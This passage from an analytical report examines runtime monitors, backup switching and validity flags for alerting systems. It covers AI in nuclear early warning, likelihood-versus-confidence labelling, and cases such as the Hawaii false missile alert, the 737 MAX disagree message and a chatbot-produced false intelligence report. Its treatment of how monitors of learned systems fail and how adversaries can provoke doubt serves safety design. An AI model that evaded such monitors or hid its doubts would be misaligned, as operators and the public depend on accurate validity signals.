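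Engineers like this design because they have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple backup, and can then update the complex controller without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this promise "separation". It argues that nobody had stated precisely when the promise holds, and that a common way of certifying such systems breaks it.

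The guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from that model. The backup, like the main model, is therefore validated only for certain conditions. If both read the same broken sensor, both will probably fail.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the same arrangement for neural networks, with a decision block that switches to a more trustworthy but less capable controller when it detects an error. A hospital could similarly replace a learned model with a fixed table of points for abnormal heart rate, breathing and temperature, provided someone had tested the table on similar patients. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the learned controller instead loses authority gradually as the system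 nears the edge of its justified operating conditions. An alerting pipeline could likewise lose permission to sound public sirens before it loses permission to notify an operator.

The F-16's backup has a safe action available, because pulling up is the right response to nearly every imminent crash into the ground. An alerting pipeline has no such action. Missing a real event and sending a false alert both cause harm, so its designers have to weigh one against the other.

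### How likely the event has to be

Let p be the probability of the event, L_false the loss from acting on a false alarm, and L_miss the loss from failing to act on a real event. Acting costs (1 − p) × L_false on average, and not acting costs p × L_miss. Acting is better if

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

If a missed event is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a missed event, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%.

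The p in this rule must account for the chance that conditions are invalid, so it is not the confidence shown on the alert. Suppose a pipeline reports a very rare event with 99.9% confidence. If that figure is accurate in valid conditions and the alert carries no information about the event in invalid ones, then p is about 0.999 times the probability that conditions are valid, given the alert. The last column below shows how much doubt is acceptable for each decision.

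| Cost of a missed event compared with a false alarm | Act if p is above | Act unless the chance of invalid conditions exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 1.0% | 99% |
| 10 times as much | 9.1% | 91% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| One-tenth as much | 90.9% | 9% |
| One-hundredth as much | 99.0% | 0.9% |
| One-thousandth as much | 99.9% | Never act on this alert alone |

Suppose a missile warning arrives and there is a 50% chance that the pipeline is outside its validated conditions. A message telling people to take cover belongs near the top of the table, because a false alarm causes fright and disruption, whereas failing to warn people of a real attack could kill many of them. A retaliatory strike belongs at the bottom, because retaliating against an attack that never happened would start a nuclear war. So the same 50% doubt supports sending the take-cover message and withholding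 the strike. A pipeline that reduces its doubt to a single decision, "valid" or "invalid", will get one of these two actions wrong.

A low threshold doesn't justify every alert. In the example from the first section, the event had a probability of only 0.2%, although the system displayed 99.9% confidence. Sending a take-cover message would make sense only if a missed event did at least 500 times as much harm as a false alarm.

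The losses in the formula are much harder to estimate than they look. A false alarm does more harm if it makes people ignore the next one, so L_false is larger when a pipeline raises many false alarms. The loss from not retaliating immediately depends on whether a country could still retaliate later. Calabria (2026) writes in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that the American arsenal is for now secure from attack and could deliver a second strike against any adversary. If so, the United States would lose relatively little by waiting, though he also expects AI to help countries find weaknesses in each other's nuclear forces.

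### What a few seconds of waiting are worth

Besides acting or not acting, the pipeline can usually wait to see if more evidence arrives. Waiting reduces both kinds of mistake but makes some of the harm unavoidable.

Take a missed event that costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and an alert with p = 5%. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, sending the alert now has an expected loss of 0.95. Suppose that a second, independent source will report soon, and that it confirms 99% of real events and mistakenly confirms 1% of false ones. If the pipeline waits and alerts only on confirmation, the expected loss has three parts:

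- Real events that the second source misses: 0.05 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.05
- False alarms that it confirms: 0.95 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01
- Harm from the delay: 0.05 × 0.99 × 100 × d = 4.95d

Here d is the share of the preventable harm that the delay makes unavoidable. The total is 0.06 + 4.95d, which is less than 0.95 if d is below about 18%.

For the false Nevada earthquake alert of December 2025, waiting five seconds would have made d large in Carson City and close to zero in San Francisco.

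Waiting for confirmation also has no value if the result can't change the decision. If p starts at 50% in the same example, a failure to confirm lowers it only to 1%, which is still just above the threshold. The pipeline should send the alert immediately, even if waiting would do no harm.

A missile warning leaves minutes to respond instead of seconds. In the earlier illustration, an infrared alarm had a 50% chance of being real, and a lack of radar detections cut this to 1%. If the radars did report missiles, and had a 1% chance of reporting them when there were none, the probability of a real attack would rise to 99.0%, slightly below the 99.01% needed when a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a missed event. Two good sources would not quite be enough for a strike even at that ratio, and most people would probably put the ratio much higher.

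People can take reversible steps while they wait. Starting bomber engines in June 1980 had few drawbacks, so even a small probability of a real attack justified it. But such steps can be risky, because the other side may see them and conclude that an attack is coming.

Any hold on an alert needs a deadline and a default action if the deadline passes without a decision. The latest time to decide is the expected arrival time of the harm minus the time people need to respond. The pipeline also has to distinguish a second source that is working but detected nothing from one that is broken, because only a working source's negative result is evidence against the event.

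### Problems with handing over and holding back

Handing over to a person can give them the hardest cases with the least time, because the monitor passes on the inputs that the software can't handle, and does so after both have used some of the available time. The warnings in the F-16 were in effect a handover to an unconscious pilot.

A conscious person may not do much better, because people tend to trust automated systems too much and overlook problems those systems haven't flagged (automation bias). *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses a September 2026 CNN report that the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. It isn't publicly known how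 the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered, so the case is weak evidence about which safeguards work. But it does show that involving people at each stage did not stop the error early.

When the pipeline hands over to a person, it needs to give them evidence separate from the data in doubt and enough time to read it. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs strategic plans at the US Air Force's nuclear command, has argued that AI needs a human in the loop because its output is only as good as its data. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him as saying that if the data are corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is right. A person who sees only the same corrupted data can't determine it either. The officers in 1979 and 1980 recognised the false attacks because they could check sensor data that had reached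 them by another route. If there is too little time for such a check, the default should apply.

Another objection is that a pipeline which often abstains leaves its users without a system. The three runway monitors together rejected 41% of images, for example. Switching to a backup reduces this problem. Suppose a model catches 90% of events, a simple backup rule catches 60%, and a monitor rejects the model's output for 10% of events. Shutting down in those cases lowers the catch rate to 81%, while switching to the backup lowers it only to 87%. The difference is larger if real events tend to look unfamiliar. If the monitor rejects 40% of them, the catch rate is 54% with a shutdown and 78% with the backup.

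Better switching rules can help too. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to decide when a backup should take over from an experimental controller. In simulations with aircraft models, the program guaranteed safety while leaving the experimental controller in charge for longer than existing methods did. The guarantee relies on knowing what the aircraft could do next. A hospital can't predict its patients that exactly, so it would have to base its switching rule on test results.

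An adversary can also provoke doubt on purpose. Someone planning an attack has a reason to create signs of invalid conditions if those signs shut the pipeline down, and so does someone who wants a forceful response if doubt triggers one. When the interference is deliberate, an alert in invalid conditions might be more likely to be real than the background rate suggests. Designers can reduce the danger by using a fallback that depends on different inputs, telling operators about any sudden loss of validity, and ensuring that doubt alone can't start anything irreversible.

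### Positions on AI in nuclear warning

Governments have said more about who may order a nuclear strike than about what to do with a doubtful warning. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

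The statement doesn't mention warning systems. A president who personally ordered retaliation because of a false alert would still have complied with it. American policy at the time was broader. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that the policy required a human in the loop for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons, and "informing" could include warning.

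American commanders have generally accepted that limit while asking for more AI within it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in November 2024 that he would rather bring a president options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. According to the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, he told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. At a military conference that year, Neuman said the United States would lose if it didn't consider AI, and called speed probably the most critical benefit. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force acknowledged the risks but thought robust testing, validation and oversight could mitigate some of them.

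Cotton's argument has some force, because time saved on processing can be used for corroboration. The retired general John Shanahan, whom the Heritage Foundation also quotes, wrote in 2025 that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions would probably outweigh the benefits. The disagreement is largely about what happens to the saved time. AI makes a mistaken launch less likely if commanders use that time to wait for a second source, but they won't have it if they or their adversaries come to expect faster decisions.

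On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and not only over the decision to launch. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this principle into practice. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States, Britain and France had all endorsed human control in their own statements, so their votes don't show that they reject the principle.

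On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to speed up its use of advanced AI while keeping it reliable and controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that a Pentagon unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data with AI to identify threats. She thinks AI could improve warning, for example by comparing the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles and by recognising faulty sensors. Both tasks are forms of novelty detection, so a new type of missile might not match the known ones, just as a record-breaking storm can look like a sensor fault.

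Systems that try to predict missile launches are also starting to use AI, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. A predicted launch would be harder to corroborate than an actual one, because early-warning satellites and radars detect missiles only after launch. Other satellites can photograph a missile on the ground, but a photograph may not show whether anyone is about to fire it.

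Arms-control groups have proposed more than keeping a human in the loop. In the September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for independent reviews of nuclear systems that take AI into account. She warned that earlier reviews may have relied on an assumption that no longer holds, that people can adequately test and validate the technology. Her warning is the closest any of these proposals comes to the problem of validated conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* asks several American defence and nuclear agencies to jointly develop a way to assess the risks, with early-warning sensors among the first expected uses.

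In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), also published in September, Daryl Kimball proposed three measures relevant to a doubtful warning. Nuclear-armed states would formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. They would discuss automated "firebreaks" that prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and they would move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. In November, the association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise called for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

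A firebreak suits a decision with a 99% threshold because it makes inaction the default, but it would be dangerous if it also blocked warnings to the public. Moving away from prompt retaliation would probably help more, because it makes waiting less risky. It would help even when no monitor had detected a problem with the warning.

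## How an alert should say that its validity is in doubt

When a monitor detects that an alert may not be valid, the simplest way to tell the reader is to lower the probability shown in the alert, for example from 99.9% to 60%. This needs no new field and no extra training, but it leaves out the reason for the doubt, which is often the most useful information for the reader.

### Two alerts that both show 60%

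Suppose alert A comes from a pipeline inside its validated conditions, where testers found that six in ten such alerts were right. Alert B comes from a pipeline that calculates a 99.9% probability of the event but has a 40% chance of being outside its validated conditions. If the event is very unlikely when the pipeline is outside those conditions, the overall probability is about 0.6 × 0.999, or roughly 60%, the same as for alert A.

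A reader who has to act at once and can't find out anything more would take the same action on both alerts, because the decision rule uses only the overall probability. The difference matters when there is time to check something. If a false alarm and a missed event each count as a loss of 1, acting on either alert has an expected loss of 0.4. For alert B, a quick test of whether the pipeline is within its validated conditions would remove almost all the uncertainty about the event. The reader would act if the pipeline passed and do nothing if it failed, which would reduce the expected loss to about 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006. The same test wouldn't reduce the expected loss for alert A, because that pipeline is already known to be working normally.

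The two kinds of alert also differ when several arrive together. Ten alerts like A, from unrelated places, probably include about six real events. Ten alerts like B that share one possible fault have a 60% chance of being nearly all real and a 40% chance of being all false. A dispatcher who saw only "60%" on each of the ten B alerts might send crews to the first six places, which would be the wrong response whether the alerts were real or false.

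The 60% for alert B may also be made up, because nobody has measured how often the pipeline alerts in untested conditions. Without a reasonable estimate of that rate, an alert that says "this figure may be meaningless" is more accurate than one that gives a percentage.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence and climate reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, does not let analysts put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines seven steps of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). Confidence is a judgement about the basis for the estimate, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst could write that an attack is likely, then say in a new sentence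 that they have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on a single source.

The rule has not worked very well. A 2024 critique from the US National Intelligence University, based on information up to April 2019, reports that assessments combining the two confused senior readers, and that agencies disagreed about what the confidence levels meant. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried a similar idea in 1976, giving a percentage for each judgement and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material, but later dropped the experiment.

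The critique also argues that likelihood and confidence are distinct but not independent, because the same evidence determines both. For example, it calls it nonsensical to say that an invasion is almost certain while having low confidence in that judgement. An analyst who distrusts the sources doesn't have good grounds for being almost certain.

An alerting pipeline can easily print "99.9%" beside "low confidence", because the program that calculates the 99.9% doesn't use the monitor's findings. The reader then has to resolve the contradiction. A conditional statement avoids it: "If the sensors are working, a launch is almost certain. The sensors may not be working." The first sentence gives the probability that the testers measured, and the second gives the reason it may not apply.

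The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a stricter rule about when to give a number. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the evidence and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a range of probabilities, so "likely" means 66 to 100%. Report writers should give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If the process is poorly understood, they should describe the evidence without assigning a confidence level. They must not use "about as likely as not", which means 33 to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Under these rules, an alert with a doubtful 99.9% would remove the number instead of lowering it to 60%.

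Even experts let a stated confidence level affect how they interpret a likelihood term. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who were writing these reports. Each expert saw the terms "likely" and "very unlikely", with either high or medium confidence, and gave the range of probabilities they thought each combination meant. The ranges were wider with medium confidence, although the guidance defines each term by one fixed range. Widening the range is a sensible reaction to weaker evidence, but it means a reader can't recover the probability the author had in mind. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that the panel had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that the differences between its scales were unclear.

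Someone with ten seconds to take cover will not do better than these experts. But a pipeline's validity is often easier to describe than the strength of evidence about the climate, because it can depend on yes-or-no facts, such as whether a sensor passed its self-test or whether the software has been running for longer than the testers tried. An alert can state such facts in plain words, without a five-step scale.

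### Removing a reading or flagging it

Aircraft displays warn pilots about bad data in two ways. If a computer detects that a reading is invalid, the display typically removes it and shows a flag or a cross in its place, so that nobody uses it by mistake. If two sensors disagree and the computer can't tell which is wrong, the display keeps the readings and adds a message. On Boeing aircraft, for example, IAS DISAGREE means the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings differ.

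Removing a reading works well when a pilot has another instrument to use. It is riskier for an alert, because the screen is also empty when there is nothing to report. An alerting pipeline that withdraws its estimate therefore needs to display a message in its place, such as "No valid estimate since 02:14".

According to Business Jet Traveler, a congressional inquiry found that a similar message did not work on some 80% of the Boeing 737 MAX fleet. Two sensors on the plane's nose measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an AOA DISAGREE message should have appeared when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* explains that the company intended the message to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had also bought an optional display of the angle. Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake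 in 2017, within several months of the first deliveries, according to a company statement carried by ASDNews (2019). Engineering News' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA* reports that Boeing waited 13 months before informing the regulator in November 2018. By then a MAX had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and a second crash in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed another 157.

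In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. Boeing argued that the message was not a safety feature, saying in a statement reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Boeing assures all MAX will have activated alert* that it provided "supplemental information only". This is partly right, since a message on the display would not have stopped MCAS from acting on the false reading.

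But a validity flag can help people outside the cockpit. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the missing message had contributed to the first crash. The faulty sensor had been on the aircraft during its previous flight, but the crew had no message to report, so the mechanics lacked a clue that would have pointed them to the sensor. The flag also needs to reach any software that acts on the reading. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

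A pilot who saw no AOA DISAGREE message could reasonably have assumed that the sensors agreed, but on most of the fleet the message could never have appeared. A validity flag therefore needs at least three values: "passed", "failed" and "not checked". GPS receivers already distinguish a failed check from an unavailable one. The flag should also have its own format. In 1980, NORAD's line checks used the same format as its attack warnings, so one wrong digit turned a line check into a report of an attack.

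### Do graded alarms help?

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that show how likely an event is, not only whether the system has detected one. Participants' main task was to keep a pointer on a moving target. They also had to decide whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition, with help from a simulated monitor that showed the likelihood of a signal through colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. In a later two-task experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people trusted graded alarms more than on-off ones, followed them more often and did better on both tasks. Performance was best when people could also check the raw data.

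Graded alarms can reduce the damage false alarms do to people's responses. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy if missed events do serious harm. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are real, and that responding to a false alarm does one unit of harm and missing a real event does 100. Responding to every alarm does 75 units of harm. Responding to a random quarter of them catches about six real events and misses 19, which does nearly 1,900 units. Now suppose the system labels 40 alarms "likely", of which 20 are real, and 60 "possible", of which five are real. People who match the rate within each group respond to half of the first group and a twelfth of the second,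 and catch about ten real events instead of six.

However, people would catch an average of only 0.4 of the five real events labelled "possible", compared with 1.25 without the labels. If the label reflects doubt about the pipeline, the alerts people neglect could include the record-breaking events that look unfamiliar to a monitor. Doubt about validity should therefore not simply lower an alert's grade.

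The grades in these experiments described how likely the event was, as a percentage would, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a separate statement that the percentage may not apply. The closest evidence comes from studies of forecasts and AI advice.

### For and against showing uncertainty

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated winter nights. Salting cost money, but a freeze on untreated roads cost much more. Participants saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation, and the false-alarm rate varied between groups. Slightly lowering that rate did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of a freeze improved their compliance and decisions. This is good evidence that ordinary people can use a probability, at least if they have time to think and plenty of practice.

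The main argument against adding validity flags to alerts is that clinicians may see too many of them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to reminders in an electronic records system. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional one in the same visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. This was an observational study of ordinary reminders, but clinicians would probably also start to ignore a validity flag that appeared on every second alert.

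Ignoring such a flag could even be reasonable. In the runway experiment, about 24% of the results the three monitors rejected were wrong, compared with 18% of those they accepted, so a pilot who learned to ignore the flag would lose little. Designers should measure this difference before adding a flag to an alert, because a flag that hardly changes the chance of an error only uses up attention.

False alarms may also make people less willing to rely on a system when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid monitored for system failures. When the aid missed failures, this mainly affected how much the students relied on its silence. False alarms affected both that reliance and how the students responded to alarms, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did. By analogy, a validity flag that often appears for no good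 reason could make operators doubt the pipeline even when no flag appears.

### How people use AI advice on unfamiliar inputs

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether people who receive AI advice notice when the input is strange and compensate for the model's weakness. With help from a model, participants predicted whether defendants would break the law again or guessed people's professions from short biographies. Only some of the cases resembled the model's training data.

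The model was less accurate on the unfamiliar cases, which gave people more room to improve on it. The gap between the human-AI teams and the model alone was smaller on these cases, but the teams still had no clear advantage. Some participants could also explore the model's reasoning by changing the input and watching the prediction change. They found this useful, but it improved their accuracy only a little, if at all, and may have reinforced their biases. An explanation shows how the model reached its answer, and it can be clear even when the model was never trained for the question. A direct statement that the input is unfamiliar would be shorter and probably more useful, though this experiment did not test one.

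The wording of such a statement matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because fewer of them accepted its mistakes. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants still accepted some wrong answers with either phrasing.

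*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots, when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's confidence is informative, which is in doubt outside its validated conditions, so an alert's wording should instead follow the result of a separate monitor.

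In both studies, hedged language worked by making people less willing to accept an answer. That helps someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, but it could harm someone who has seven seconds to get under a table.

### Hawaii: 38 minutes to correct a false alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a ballistic missile warning with instructions to seek shelter. The message ended "This is not a drill." The state's emergency agency did not send a correction to those phones until 8:45.

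The mistake began with an unannounced drill, according to the US Federal Communications Commission's report (2018). A supervisor telephoned the warning officers and played a recording that imitated a military command. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer who sent the alert later said he had believed the attack was real, though other officers on duty heard the same call and understood that it was an exercise. The recording contradicted itself about whether it was real, and both statements were ordinary speech that a listener could miss. The officer's software offered drills and real alerts side by side, and one person could send either.

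The agency learned of its mistake almost at once and confirmed with the military within a few minutes that there was no missile. It cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped the system from sending the message to more phones but did not send a new message to the phones that already had it. The agency had not prepared a correction, so its staff had to work out what kind of message to use and then write it. They posted a denial on social media at about 8:20, but it reached only people who happened to be looking there.

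For 33 of the 38 minutes, the system's internal status was "cancelled" while the public still had an active missile warning. A prepared correction that needed only two people's approval could have prevented most of that delay.

### Baltimore County: a cancellation that did not arrive in time

The gun-detection software in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses a model trained to recognise weapons in security camera images. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School who had been holding an empty bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him before finding that he had no weapon.

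The pipeline included a human check, which worked. The district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon, according to the school principal's letter to families. The principal nevertheless reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. News reports said that the principal had not realised the alert was cancelled.

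*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) contrasts this kind of mistake with a similar system in another district that identified six real firearms. The software can evidently be useful, so the question is how to pass on the result of the review. In Baltimore County the alert and the cancellation were separate messages, and the principal acted on the first. If the alert had been marked "Not yet reviewed, result within 60 seconds", she would have known a second message was coming. The cancellation also needed to go to everyone who might have passed the alert on, including the police, with a request to confirm they had seen it.

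### A chatbot's mistake in a trusted format

In the ship incident of spring 2026, the doubt about the AI's findings disappeared before the analyst sent the report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

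That second step made the mistake much more dangerous. Lillis and Cohen point out that military officials trust reports in this format. Readers might have checked the answer if they had seen it come from a chatbot, but a normal report didn't prompt them to. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report. One source said it had "almost started a war". The account comes from four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to CNN's request for comment, so some details could be wrong.

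ODNI's standards already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods. A sentence such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no person has checked the manifest" would have met that requirement. But relying on analysts to write that sentence fails when they don't see a problem. Lillis and Cohen's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust these tools uncritically, and that the government had no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Software would be more reliable if it automatically attached the origin of each statement and blocked any finished report with an origin missing.

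A field that marks an alert's validity as doubtful helps only if the system receiving the alert can read it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an investigation into a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in late February 2026. Investigators identified two central failures: an intelligence analyst's note was missed, and systems did not exchange information. A warning existed but did not reach the people choosing the target.

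### The Nevada alert, rewritten

The table below is a hypothetical message, based on the false earthquake alert of 4 December 2025, that shows what separate fields could look like. The magnitude, place, number of stations and predicted arrival times come from the real alert. The 12 quiet stations are invented, and the wording assumes software that recognises shared communications links and counts stations that should have detected something.

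| Field | Version for operators | Version for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Event estimate | If the readings are real: magnitude 5.9, 23 km east of Carson City. Strong waves reach Carson City in 7 seconds and Reno in 12. | Earthquake. Drop, cover, hold on. |
| Validity status | IN DOUBT | Not shown in the first alert |
| Reason | Three of the five stations share one communications link. | Not shown |
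| Corroboration | Nearby stations that should have detected the earthquake by now: 12. Stations that did: 0. Satellite navigation: not able to confirm an earthquake of this size. | Not shown |
| Next update | In 5 seconds. If no other station detects shaking by then, the system cancels the alert and sends the correction. | Sent as a new message |

The event estimate begins with "if", so it doesn't contradict the status below it. The alert gives no percentage because nobody has measured how often alerts are right when several stations share a faulty link. The corroboration field distinguishes sources that detected nothing from a source that could not have detected anything, so that operators don't count the satellite data as evidence against the earthquake. The last field states the deadline and what happens if nobody intervenes.

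Operators won't have time to read all five fields before the first public alert goes out, but they need them in the following seconds and minutes, when someone has to decide whether to extend the alert, cancel it or send a technician. Software can use the status field immediately. A railway could slow its trains on a doubtful alert, since that is easy to reverse, but wait for a valid one before shutting down a power supply that takes hours to restart. A newsroom's software could display "unconfirmed" before a presenter reports the earthquake as fact.

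For people near the supposed epicentre, the first message should contain only the instruction to take cover. At Carson City they would have had about seven seconds. Taking cover is the right action even when the alert is in doubt, as long as it has little downside and the chance of an earthquake isn't negligible. A statement of doubt would take time to read and might persuade some people to stay where they were. However, leaving it out hides a known doubt, and repeated false alerts that gave no sign of doubt could damage trust more than ones that did. A quick follow-up message admitting the mistake can address much of this problem.

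In San Francisco, by contrast, the system had time to hold the alert until the doubt was resolved. If it had sent the alert anyway, people there would have had time to read "Unconfirmed. Next update in 20 seconds." It therefore makes sense to show the public the validity status when they have time to read it and it could change what they do.

Everyone who received the first alert should also receive the correction, by the same route:

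> CANCELLED: The 8:07 a.m. earthquake alert for the Carson City area was a mistake. No earthquake happened. You can stop taking cover. If you get another alert, take cover again. The next update will come by 9 a.m.

This is about 200 characters, well within the 360 that American emergency messages to newer phones allow. It gives no cause because officials did not know the cause on the day of the alert. The agency should write the text in advance and leave blanks for the time and place. Bittle (2026) notes in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information. Asking AI to write the correction under pressure is also risky. Bittle describes a county official in Alabama who used a chatbot to make a hurricane graphic that was inaccurate.

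Existing technology can carry most of these fields. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for emergency messages, labels each message as real, an exercise or a test, and can identify it as an update or cancellation of an earlier one. It has a field for how certain the event is, with "Unknown" as a separate choice from "Possible" or "Unlikely". It has no standard field for whether the sender's system is within its validated conditions, but a sender could add one.

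In December 2025, ShakeAlert's safeguards failed to recognise false signals, so a status field based on those safeguards would probably have read "VALID" and made the resulting alert more convincing. An accurate message would have listed the checks the system had run and marked shared communications links "not checked".
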